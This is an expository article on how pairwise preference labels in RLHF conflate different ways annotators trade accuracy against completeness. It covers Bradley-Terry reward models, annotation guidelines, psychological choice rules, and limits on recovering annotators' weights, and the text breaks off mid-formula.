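# What a single preference label means when both responses mix good and bad parts

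## What a preference label records when both responses are mixed

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better overall. Companies that build language models collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train models towards the kind of answer people prefer, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) splits the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they optimise the language model to produce responses that score well.

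Annotators judge complete responses, which are rarely all good or all bad. One response may get its facts right but skip half the question, while the other covers the whole question but gets facts wrong. In a mixed pair like this, neither response is at least as good as the other in every respect. To give a single verdict, the annotator has to decide how much factual errors matter compared with missing content, but the label records only the verdict, not the reasoning behind it.

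### The boiling-water example

Suppose a user asks why water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude and how to adjust cooking for it. Response A explains the cause (thinner air presses less on the water) and recommends longer cooking times, but it gives a wrong boiling point. Response B has no errors but leaves out the cooking advice.

An attribute is any quality on which responses can differ. We can score responses A and B on three attributes and subtract B's score from A's on each. The numbers here are invented but not unusual.

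| Attribute | A minus B | Equal weights | Accuracy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Completeness | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Clarity | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | | +1 (A wins) | −2 (B wins) |

Two annotators could agree on every number in the "A minus B" column and still give opposite labels if they use different aggregation rules. An aggregation rule is the way a person combines judgments of several attributes into one verdict. With a weighted sum, the label here switches from A to B when the accuracy weight passes 4/3. A weight of 1.3 favors A, while weights of 1.4 and 14 both produce the same label, B.

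A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, because enough merit on one attribute can outweigh a fault on another. Some annotators may instead treat any false figure as disqualifying (a non-compensatory rule), in which case B wins no matter how useful A's cooking advice is. Others may not know the boiling point of water at altitude and so miss the mistake. For them the accuracy difference is 0 and A wins by 4. The label "A preferred" is the same whether the annotator forgave the error or never noticed it.

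### How annotators produce a label

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe in unusual detail how they built an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons. They took prompts from real conversations with chatbots, had two different models answer each one, and gave every pair of responses to three to five annotators working independently. Annotators first rated each response on five scales, such as correctness and clarity. Then they chose a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. The preference scale has no zero, so someone who finds the two responses equal must still choose one. The only other option is for pairs in which neither response is valid.

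To combine several verdicts into one label, Wang and colleagues first discarded any pair that even one annotator had marked invalid. For the rest, they kept the three verdicts closest to each other, dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, and otherwise took the rounded average. That average can be zero, even though no annotator could choose zero. Pairs with a score of zero stay in the published data, but the reward models aren't trained on them.

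This filter probably removes a larger share of mixed pairs than of other pairs. Wang and colleagues take a large disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. But an honest difference of opinion about whether a wrong number is worse than a missing answer would look the same in the data, and the pair would also be removed. The dataset's inter-annotator agreement (how often, or how far beyond chance, different annotators give the same label) is very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that figure covers only the verdicts left after filtering.

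Other projects use different labeling procedures. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) hides from annotators which model wrote each response and reshuffles the letters A and B for every pair, so that neither letter consistently refers to one model. Many projects also allow ties. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of creative writing about images, permits a tie when both responses are similarly strong or similarly weak, or when their advantages cancel out. All three cases are recorded as "tie", although only the last is necessarily a mixed pair.

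Strength of preference has a similar problem, because a "2" from one group of annotators may not mean the same as a "2" from another. In the Wang data, one vendor's annotators mostly rated one response or the other "better", while a second vendor's annotators, who handled the multilingual prompts, gave ratings clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, but say the multilingual prompts may instead have been easier.

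### From label to training signal

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the responses, and A ≻ B means that an annotator prefers A to B. The reward model's scores for A and B as answers to x are r(x, A) and r(x, B). The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the score gaps equaled the weighted sums from the boiling-water example, annotators would choose A about 73% of the time when it leads by 1 and about 12% of the time when it trails by 2. Adding ten points to both scores would not change these probabilities.

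This formula gives each response a single number, with no separate terms for accuracy, completeness or clarity. Any trade-off the annotators made among these qualities is reflected only in that number.

Developers fit the scores by adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l is the one that lost. If the annotator chose A and the model scores A one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31. If the model scores A two points lower, the penalty is 2.13, and training raises A's score relative to B's. *CHEEMS* also adds a term that discourages large scores, to keep training stable.

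A reward model can learn from ties and strength of preference if its training targets are probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on one of its language models, describes a reward model trained this way. Gold-standard pairs got a target of 0.999, gold-standard ties got 0.5, and some of the other targets were based on how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 0.999 corresponds to a score gap of about 6.9 and 0.5 to no gap. No gap is also the right target for two nearly identical responses, so the target doesn't distinguish them from a pair whose large merits and large faults cancel out. Cohere also builds pairs from separate ratings of the two responses, but it leaves ties out of those.

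Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, write out the standard version. The loss has the same shape as before, but the score of a response y is now

s(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training would produce y in answer to x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant that sets the scale (0.1 in their runs). A response scores well if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference model. Sun and colleagues apply the loss to the entire response, reasoning and final answer together.

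Lambert contrasts RLHF, which works at the level of the response, with instruction tuning, which updates a model word by word towards a given text. If A wins the boiling-water comparison, the winning response includes the wrong boiling point. Credit assignment means working out which parts of a response led to its label, and neither loss has a term for it.

### What the guidelines leave to the annotator

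Annotation instructions are the obvious place to settle a trade-off, but some give little guidance. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) told annotators that task fulfilment was "the most important rule", but also that "it's not necessary to check off all rules perfectly", and asked them to choose the response that followed the rules to the highest extent. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) used closely similar instructions to evaluate a multilingual model and asked annotators to use ties sparingly. For the boiling-water pair, these instructions seem to favour A, which at least attempts the whole task, but annotators must still decide for themselves whether an answer with a wrong boiling point fulfils it.

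Wen and colleagues define harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness in detail. Their general guidelines don't rank the three, though their guidelines for particular types of prompt do balance them. Annotators score each response from 0 to 5. A 3 means the response basically meets the user's needs, with minor errors of limited impact, and both boiling-water answers could easily score 3. When two responses are close enough to get the same score, annotators compare them directly on "overall user preference without detailed scoring criteria". Annotators also highlight the faulty passages.

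The several pages of instructions from Wang and colleagues come closest to a real ordering of criteria. Annotators should look first at overall helpfulness, then at correctness and completeness, then at clarity. Length and complexity normally matter only as tie-breakers. This ordering is less decisive for a mixed pair because overall helpfulness summarizes all the other qualities, so the top criterion is more or less the verdict the annotator is trying to reach. Correctness and completeness share a single line, so the boiling-water trade-off falls within one criterion. That line lists instruction following before factual accuracy, but the instructions don't specify whether it outranks accuracy.

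They do add one useful principle, which is to weigh the overall impact of mistakes and ignore how many there are. In their example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right, because the winner was the main thing the user asked for. (In the creative-writing study, annotators similarly must not choose a response by counting which one wins more checklist items.) Impact is a good guide when a question has one main point, but the boiling-water question has two.

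The rules for strength make the choice harder. An annotator should choose "much better" if one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, which favors B, but also if one answer follows all the instructions and the other does not, which favors A. An annotator can resolve this by reading "entirely correct" to include completeness, as the top score on the correctness scale does. Then only the second rule applies, and A is much better. Another careful annotator could read "entirely correct" without completeness and be just as faithful to the text.

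Sun and colleagues put correctness first. Annotators consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when two responses are tied in correctness and in how they handle misleading hints, and they may declare a tie. The labels matched an automatic check of the final answers in 94.9% of 1,500 comparisons, so a reader can be fairly sure that correctness decided a given label. But correctness was easier to judge here, because annotators had the reference answer and each question had only one right answer. The study also used the labels to audit a benchmark's scoring, not to train a model. The rule doesn't specify how to judge an accurate answer that covers only half the question.

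Letting annotators decide how to weigh the good and bad parts is defensible. Developers ask people for preferences because they can't write down in advance what makes an answer good, and a strict order of priorities would replace the annotators' values with the guideline writer's. However, an annotator could reach "A is better" by any of several rules, and the label doesn't record which one they used.

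### Three questions about one label

If the boiling-water pair is labeled "A preferred", explaining how the annotator reached that choice requires evidence from people: their stated reasons, their separate ratings of each attribute, experiments that change one attribute at a time, and repeat judgments of the same pair. Wang and colleagues searched their annotators' written reasons for keywords. About 49% contained a word linked to correctness, about as many contained one linked to coherence, and 31% mentioned length or detail. They acknowledge that this method misses a lot. A keyword also shows only that the annotator thought of a quality, not how much it affected the choice.

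What an outsider can infer from the label is mostly a mathematical question. Given the attribute scores in the table, and assuming a weighted sum in which only the accuracy weight is unknown, "A preferred" implies that this weight is at most 4/3. If either the scores or the assumption is missing, the label doesn't establish even that bound. Proofs about which rules fit a given set of labels are relevant here, and so are repeated labels, since a 60 to 40 split among annotators provides information that a single label can't.

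A reward model receives only two texts and a label marking which should score higher, so it can lower its loss by rewarding any feature that is more common in preferred responses. If annotators usually prefer fuller answers, and those answers are usually longer, the model can improve by rewarding length even if no annotator cared about length. Analyses of large preference datasets show which features are associated with preferred responses. Training studies can then test what a model learned, for instance by comparing whole-response labels (any single judgment of a complete response or pair) with part-by-part feedback, where annotators judge a sentence, a step or a named quality. In step-by-step reasoning, these two approaches are called outcome supervision, which uses a judgment of the final result only, and process supervision, which uses a judgment of each step.

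An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An annotator can carefully weigh accuracy against completeness, and a reward model trained on the resulting labels can still score responses mostly by length. Conversely, a model might learn a sensible average trade-off from thousands of pairs with different mixtures of faults, even though no single label shows how much weight an annotator gave each fault.

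## How people weigh good and bad parts in a single choice

We need to know how an annotator combined A's good and bad points to explain why she preferred it. Psychologists and economists have studied choices between cars, jobs and bets for decades, and they have proposed quite different rules for how people combine good and bad points. The table applies the main ones to the boiling-water pair, in which A scores 3 points lower than B on accuracy but 3 points higher on completeness and 1 point higher on clarity.

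| Rule | Applied to the boiling-water pair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | A leads by 1 with equal weights, B by 2 if accuracy counts double | Depends on the weights |
| Averaging over the parts of each response | A scores 1.3, B scores 3 | B |
| Strict priority order, accuracy first | B leads on accuracy | B |
| Strict priority order, completeness first | A leads on completeness | A |
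| Elimination by aspects, equal importance | Only A is complete, only A is very clear, only B is error-free | A two times in three |
| Veto on any false statement | A is out | B |
| Limited trade-off, M = 1.5 | 3 − 1.5 × 3 = −1.5 in both directions | Neither |

### How the rules work

Weighted adding is the standard assumption in economics. It requires a common scale that sets how many points of completeness a point of accuracy is worth. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that no such universal scale exists, and that people can compare options only with respect to a particular goal, motivation or state. On their view, neither response in the boiling-water pair is better overall until the annotator settles on a purpose. A is better for someone boiling potatoes, and B for someone writing a physics handout.

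Averaging comes from the psychologist Norman Anderson, who studied how people form an overall impression from several pieces of information. Birnbaum (1974) explains in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* that adding and averaging both weight each item, but in averaging the weights must sum to 1. The two rules are equivalent when the number of items is fixed, so averaging the three attribute differences with equal weights would still favor A, by a third of a point.

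Adding and averaging can favor different responses when one response has more parts than the other. Suppose the explanation is worth 3 points in either response, A's cooking advice is worth 2 and its wrong figure is worth −1. A has the higher total, 4 to 3, but the lower average, 1.3 to 3. Without the wrong figure, A would still average only 2.5, because the advice is worth less than the explanation. Anderson's model also includes an initial impression, which reduces this effect. If that impression has a value of 0 and counts as much as one part, the corrected A averages about 1.7 and B averages 1.5, so the extra advice raises the average.

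Birnbaum reports that experiments varying the number of items favor the view that people average the items' values rather than add them. Consistent with averaging, Seta, Haire and Seta (2008), in *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events*, found that people reacted less badly to a very bad event paired with a mildly bad one than to the very bad event alone, and chose the pair when they had to pick. If annotators judge text in the same way, adding a trivial mistake to a response with a serious one could make the response look slightly better.

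Under a strict priority order, the annotator compares the responses on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if they tie. The correctness-first instructions from Sun and colleagues are an example. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so B would win even if A were only a tenth of a point less accurate.

People may prefer to ignore small gaps, but doing so can make their choices circular. Suppose an annotator chooses the more accurate response, but treats accuracy gaps of one point or less as ties and breaks them on completeness. Response P scores 5 for accuracy and 1 for completeness, Q scores 4 and 2, and R scores 3 and 3. The annotator then prefers Q to P, R to Q, and P to R. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people make consistent and predictable circular choices under some experimental conditions. A reward model that gives each response a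 single score can't reproduce this cycle, because Q would have to score higher than P, R higher than Q, and P higher than R.

Amos Tversky also proposed elimination by aspects, in 1972. The reference entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveler who rules out every hotel with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by walking distance from the beach, then by guest reviews. In Tversky's version, chance determines which aspect comes next, with more important aspects being more likely. When there are only two options, the first aspect that one has and the other lacks settles the choice. If accuracy is twice as important as each of the other aspects, the two responses in the boiling-water example have an even chance of being chosen. An annotator following this rule could therefore give the opposite label the next day, even if her priorities and her view of both responses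 stayed the same.

Someone applying a veto rejects any response that falls below a minimum standard. This leads to the same choice here as putting accuracy first. But when both responses contain a false statement, someone who puts accuracy first picks the one with the smaller error, while someone applying a veto rejects both and needs another rule to choose.

Limited trade-off sits between weighted adding and a veto. In the version from Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice*, a person prefers one option to another if

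largest gain + M × largest loss > 0

where the loss is a negative number and M sets how strict the person is. With M at 1.5, A's lead on completeness would have to exceed 4.5 points to make up for its 3-point deficit on accuracy. Its lead on clarity has no effect, because only the largest gain and the largest loss enter the formula. B fails the same test against A, so neither response wins. (With M below 1, each response would beat the other, so the formula isn't a usable choice rule for this pair.) On an annotation form without ties, the annotator would have to choose anyway.

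Dubey and colleagues tested their rule only in simulation. They report that its choice differed from that of weighted adding on 86.5% of 5,000 random pairs with three attributes, which is hard to believe. If the attributes vary independently, one option leads on all three in about a quarter of pairs. Both rules select that option, so their choices should differ on at most about 75% of pairs. A limit on acceptable losses is plausible, but this number is weak evidence for how often such a limit would change a choice.

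### Bad parts weigh more than good ones

Weighted adding and simple averaging both imply that improving one part of a response adds the same value whatever the other parts are like. Birnbaum tested this with personality traits. In his first experiment, 300 students read pairs of adjectives, imagined a person with both traits, and rated how much they would like that person, from 1 to 9. Contrary to both rules, changing one trait from bad to good raised the rating much less when the other trait was bad.

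An averaging model fitted these ratings well once Birnbaum let the weights vary. The weights were 1.92, 1.18, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.90, from the least likeable level of trait to the most likeable, so the worst traits counted about twice as much as the best ones. The fitted values of the worst and best traits were 1.49 and 7.83, so a person with one of each should get a rating of about 3.5. Equal weights would give about 4.7.

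The pattern remained when Birnbaum reversed the rating scale, lengthened it to 20 categories, replaced it with marks on a line, or had students match each pair to another pair, which suggests that it didn't come from students using the scale unevenly. He then asked students to compare two people directly, each with two traits, on a scale where 5 meant equally likeable. When both people were phony, students preferred a trustworthy one to a mean one by 1.3 points. When both were sincere, they preferred the trustworthy one by about 2.5 points. For the boiling-water pair, this would mean that A's wrong figure both lowers its score and makes the cooking advice count for less.

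The worse part of a mix counts for more when the parts are further apart. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked students how wrong it would be to do two bad things, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbor's dog. Averaging predicted the ratings well overall, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 in two experiments. But the more the two acts differed in seriousness, the further the ratings shifted towards the worse one. An average may therefore be a poor approximation for a response that mixes excellent and terrible parts, even if it is a good one for a response of even quality.

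Some evidence comes from choices as well as ratings. Birnbaum and Jou (1990) had people press a key to choose the more likeable of two people. The response times, together with ratings of the difference between the two people, again suggested that less favorable information gets more weight.

Birnbaum offers several possible reasons in the morality study. Serious misdeeds may be rarer and so more informative, they may call for action such as punishment, or people may have a more precise idea of how bad they are. The first reason applies easily to text, since a reader who catches a wrong boiling point has reason to doubt the cooking times too. But these experiments concern strangers' characters and conduct, so we can't use them to determine how much weight annotators give a factual error.

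### Rating one response and comparing two

The same person may weigh faults differently depending on whether she sees one option or two. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware at a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 8 cups, 2 of them broken, and 8 saucers, 7 of them broken. The larger set had 7 more intact pieces, and a buyer could throw the broken ones away. Some students saw only one set and named the most they would pay for it, while others saw both sets and did the same for each.

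| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 9 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Students who saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Adding seven good pieces and some broken ones to a set lowered its price by more than $9 when students saw one set at a time. When students saw both sets side by side, they valued the larger one slightly more. Hsee found a similar reversal with ice cream. Students who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup and $1.66 for 8 ounces in a large cup that wasn't full. Those who saw both servings offered more for the 8 ounces.

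Hsee argues that people judging one option on its own rely on whatever is easy to evaluate, even if it isn't what matters most. Few people know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot for a dinnerware set, but anyone can see that nine broken pieces is bad. When people see both sets, they can easily judge the number of intact pieces too. Averaging would also predict the lower price for the set with broken pieces, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the order reverses when people see both sets.

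The dinnerware sets aren't a mixed pair, because the larger one contains everything in the smaller one. Hsee also describes an earlier experiment that did involve a trade-off. One music dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. People who saw one dictionary at a time valued the newer-looking one more, while people who saw both valued the fuller one more.

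The dinnerware result has held up better for separate prices than for comparison. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a conference of the psychology society SIPS, describes a replication with 403 participants. The less-is-better effect appeared in all three repeated studies. For the dinnerware, the gap between the separate prices was 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in the original. There was weaker support for the idea that people favor the larger option when they see both. It is therefore safer to conclude that separate ratings can mislead than that comparisons reliably correct them.

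In preference data, separate ratings therefore aren't a neutral substitute for a comparison. Cohere builds some of its training pairs from separate ratings, and those pairs could favor a different response from the one annotators would choose side by side. Wang and colleagues mix the methods by having annotators rate each response before comparing the two.

In the boiling-water case, an annotator who sees only A may not know whether its boiling point is right, but one who sees only B can easily tell that it skips the cooking advice the user asked for. Separate ratings would then favor A. If B gives a different boiling point, an annotator who sees both responses can spot the conflict and has a reason to look up the figure. Someone who already knows the figure wouldn't need the comparison. Hsee expects the same of people in the ice cream business, who know what 8 ounces is worth whatever the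 size of the cup.

Comparison isn't always the better method, though. Hsee imagines a novelist who asks a critic to choose between two versions of a book. The critic reads both, but each future reader will see only one, and readers might have enjoyed the rejected version more. Chatbot users also usually see a single answer, so a side-by-side comparison may give too much weight to differences they would never notice, particularly differences of quantity. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, part of an online atlas of replications, describes a 2021 replication in which people who compared scenarios side by side overestimated how much happier an author would be after selling 160 books instead of 80. They didn't overestimate differences of kind, and the atlas records the overall outcome as mixed. If this carries over to text, a rater comparing a list of eight tips with a list of five might overvalue the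 extra three.

### Why trade-offs make choices inconsistent

Even someone who knows exactly how much each attribute matters can struggle to add up large advantages and disadvantages. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, built an economic model around this difficulty. In the model, people want the option with the highest weighted sum but get only a noisy signal of which one that is. The signal becomes clearer as this ratio rises:

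ratio = |Σ wₖdₖ| / Σ |wₖdₖ|

Here dₖ is the difference between the two options on attribute k, and wₖ is the weight of that attribute. The numerator is the net advantage of the better option. The denominator adds up all the differences without letting gains and losses cancel.

With equal weights, the boiling-water differences of −3, +3 and +1 give a net advantage of 1 and a total difference of 7, so the ratio is 1/7. If two responses are identical except that one is a point clearer, the net advantage is again 1, but the total difference is also 1, so the ratio is 1, the highest possible value. The second comparison is much easier because it involves no trade-off.

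The Bradley-Terry model does not capture this distinction. If the score gap equals the net advantage, the better response wins 73% of the time in both cases. Shubatt and Yang convert the ratio into a choice probability with an adjustable curve. With the settings they use to simulate choices between lotteries, the better option wins about 54% of the time at a ratio of 1/7 and 100% of the time at a ratio of 1.

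The model also implies that a comparison gets easier when the same net advantage comes from fewer attributes. In one example, two options differ by +7, −8 and +4, for a net advantage of 3 and a ratio of 3/19. Merging the first two differences into −1 leaves the net advantage at 3 but raises the ratio to 3/5, because part of the adding up is already done.

To test the model, Shubatt and Yang asked people to choose between phone plans with two to four kinds of cost, such as a monthly fee and a charge for data. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so the cheaper plan was always the correct answer. Half the participants could earn a bonus that depended on how much money they saved. Each person made 50 choices, with 10 of the problems appearing twice. The experiment covered 662 problems, with an average of 37 choices for each.

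When one plan was better or nearly better on every cost, people contradicted their own earlier choice about 5% of the time. The rate was more than four times as high at the lowest ratios. Across the paper's experiments on phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments, the gap between the hardest and easiest trade-offs was about 15 percentage points. People also took longer over low-ratio problems, felt less sure of their answers and made more mistakes. A straight line fitted to the phone-plan results gives an error rate of about 28% for a ratio of 1/7 and 6% for a ratio of 1.

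Shubatt and Yang knew the exact difference in cost between the plans, and accounting for it left their results unchanged, so the results don't simply reflect low-ratio problems being close calls. Two pairs of responses with the same gap in quality can therefore produce labels of very different reliability.

The model explains 36% of the variation in choice rates between phone-plan problems, which is 70% of the variation that a flexible statistical model, including a neural network, could predict from the problems' features. A rival theory, in which a given difference on an attribute seems smaller when the options vary widely on that attribute, explains 34%. Together they explain 42%, so each accounts for some variation that the other misses.

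According to the model, trade-offs make a choice between two options noisy but not biased. People still pick the better option more often than not, so asking several annotators, or the same one several times, should reduce the noise. Asking the same annotator again wouldn't correct the error if she consistently gives a fault more weight than she would on reflection.

The phone-plan experiment can't show whether people would add up costs on their own, because the task required it. Someone who rejects any response with a false statement should find the boiling-water pair easy, despite its ratio of 1/7. But in the lottery experiments, where people followed their own preferences, inconsistency still rose from 16% to nearly 30% as the ratio fell. That suggests many people try to balance gains against losses even when nobody tells them to.

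### Finding the attributes in a long text

The experiments on traits, dinnerware and phone plans all gave people a short list of attributes or a simple picture. An annotator comparing two long answers has to find the attributes first. She may have to read several paragraphs to discover that the responses give different boiling points, and then work out which is right.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people notice each attribute only with some probability, independently of the others. Suppose an annotator has a 0.9 chance of noticing that B leaves out the cooking advice and a 0.6 chance of noticing A's wrong boiling point, the probabilities used in the paper's first example. She notices both 54% of the time, and only then does she have a trade-off to make. Another 36%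 of the time she notices only B's omission and chooses A, however much she cares about accuracy.

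## What can be recovered from the labels in theory

Even if we knew the exact attribute scores of both boiling-water answers, and knew that the annotator adds up weighted attributes without mistakes, her label would leave most of her priorities undetermined. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while her weights could take infinitely many values.

A trails by 3 points on accuracy and leads by 3 on completeness and 1 on clarity. If no weight is negative, the annotator prefers A when

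−3 w_accuracy + 3 w_completeness + w_clarity > 0

which is the same as w_accuracy < w_completeness + w_clarity / 3. Setting the weights of completeness and clarity to 1 gives the earlier bound of 4/3.

Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can make the weights sum to 1. Every possible set of weights is then a point in a triangle, and each corner represents someone who cares about only one attribute. The points where A and B tie form a straight line that separates the accuracy corner, which is 37.5% of the area, from the rest of the triangle. The label "A preferred" rules out that corner and leaves the other 62.5%, which includes both someone who weighs all three attributes equally and someone who cares only about clarity. If every point was equally likely beforehand, a label on this pair carries about 0.95 bits of information on average.

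### How varied pairs narrow the weights

A pair with a different mixture of merits divides the triangle of possible weights along a different line. Suppose two responses are equally clear and one leads by 3 points on completeness. If the annotator prefers that response when it is 1 point less accurate but not when it is 2 points less accurate, accuracy must matter between 1.5 and 3 times as much to her as completeness. Her label on a pair with a 1.5-point accuracy gap would then show whether the ratio is above or below 2.

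*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that this kind of search is efficient. With m attributes, error-free answers and a permitted error of ε, the number of questions grows in proportion to m log(√m / ε). If answers are noisy, the learner can repeat each question and use the majority answer. But the method requires pairs with almost any chosen combination of attribute differences. Such pairs are easy to construct when the options are rows of numbers, but much harder when someone has to write an answer exactly 1.5 points less accurate than another.

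Developers often have to work with whatever pairs are already in a dataset. For this setting, Ge and colleagues distinguish predicting new labels from recovering the weights. If the labels contain no noise, a modest number is enough to predict new ones from the same source, but the weights may remain unknown however many labels there are. In the proof's extreme case, one response in every pair is better on every attribute. Any positive weights then predict every label perfectly, so the labels can't rule any of them out. Error-free labels reveal a trade-off only when the pairs are mixed, though these may be the hardest pairs to judge.

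Noise in people's choices can help recover the weights, because under the Bradley-Terry model a bigger score gap means a more lopsided split of choices. The percentages therefore show the size of the gap as well as its direction, so even one-sided pairs carry information about the weights. With n labels, the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as long as the attribute differences vary enough in every direction. But this extra information depends on the assumed link between gaps and percentages. If trade-offs make people less consistent than the formula predicts, as in the phone-plan experiments, the estimated weights will be wrong.

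### Where the weights stay hidden

If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, politeness adds zero to every comparison and its weight could be anything. If the fuller response is always clearer by as many points as it is fuller, the labels depend only on the sum of the weights for clarity and fullness. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 0 and 2 would fit equally well, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. To tell the two weights apart, a developer would need some full but muddled answers and some clear but thin ones.

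*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, notes that training data support meaningful comparisons only between items or features linked by similar comparisons. If a dataset compares poems only with other poems, it gives no basis for deciding whether a good poem should score higher than a good recipe.

A strict priority order is hard to tell apart from a large weight. Suppose the two responses always differ by at least 1 point in accuracy and by at most 5 points each in completeness and clarity. If completeness and clarity each have a weight of 1, any accuracy weight above 10 produces the same labels as a rule that puts accuracy first. The labels give a lower bound on the weight but can't show whether a large enough gain in completeness would outweigh a loss in accuracy for the annotator.

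A veto causes a different problem. Suppose an annotator rejects any response that scores below 5 out of 10 on accuracy, and otherwise adds up the attributes with equal weights. If A scores 6 on accuracy and B scores 9, both pass and A wins on the other attributes. If A scores 4 and B scores 7, the annotator rejects A. In both cases A differs from B by −3 on accuracy and by +3 and +1 on the other two attributes, but the labels are opposite, so no set of weights fits both. A learner that assumes a weighted sum would end up with compromise weights that don't describe how the annotator judges either pair. A more flexible reward model could fit both labels by subtracting a large penalty from any response that scores below 5 on accuracy.

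Inattention adds another unknown. In the model from Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better the response is on full reflection, β is how much attention that difference gets, and η is a bias, for example towards a familiar format. If 60% of annotators choose A, the log-odds are about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 that annotators fully notice would explain this, and so would a gap of 4 that they mostly miss (β = 0.1), or no gap at all and a bias of 0.4. Xing proves that choice percentages alone can't separate these explanations in general. Poor attention is also expensive. The number of labels needed to learn which response is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²), so a tenth of the attention means a hundred times as many labels.

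### Hidden criteria and the Borda count

All of this concerns one annotator with fixed criteria. Real datasets pool labels from many people, and one person may care about different things on different days. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model never receives, such as the annotator's identity or the goal she had in mind. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

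BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here n is the number of responses and p(a, b) is the probability that an annotator prefers a to b. The Borda count of a is its average win rate against all n responses, including a itself, with p(a, a) = 1/2.

The ranking recovered from the labels can differ from a ranking by average value. In this example, the numbers come from the paper's proof, but the descriptions of the answers are invented. The 60% of annotators who mainly want completeness value a full answer with one wrong figure at 10, and everyone else values it at 0. A short, accurate answer is valued at 3 by 90% of annotators and at 1 by the rest. Everyone values a vague answer at 2.

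| Response | Average value | Wins against full | Wins against short | Wins against vague | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, one error | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Short, accurate | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| Vague | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

The full answer has more than twice the average value of the short one, and annotators prefer it to each of the other two answers more than half the time. Preference learning still ranks the short answer first because annotators prefer it to the vague answer so reliably. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these percentages predicts that annotators prefer the short answer to the full one about 54% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time.

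A label is the same whether a response wins by 7 points or by 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking learned from labels still matches the ranking by average value if hidden criteria add the same kind of random variation to every response's value. Mixed pairs probably break this condition often, because people may value a plain, accurate answer about equally but disagree sharply about a detailed answer with a mistake in it.

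No algorithm can always recover the average difference in value between two responses from annotators' choices. Suppose half the annotators in one population value B 3 points above A and half value it 1 point below, so B is better by 1 point on average. In another population, half value B 1 point above A and half value it 3 points below, so B is worse by 1 point on average. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so an algorithm would receive the same data from each.

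Ranking by average value isn't always better. The Borda count tends to give extreme values less influence than an average does. This hurts low-income students if a college-advice chatbot learns to leave out a grant program that most of its users don't need. But it also limits how far a few people with very strong preferences can shift the ranking.

The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score. If a dataset has only two responses per prompt, the Borda count for that prompt favors the majority's choice. A reversal like the one in the table would then have to come from how the model generalizes across prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

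### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that annotators prefer a to b with probability

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

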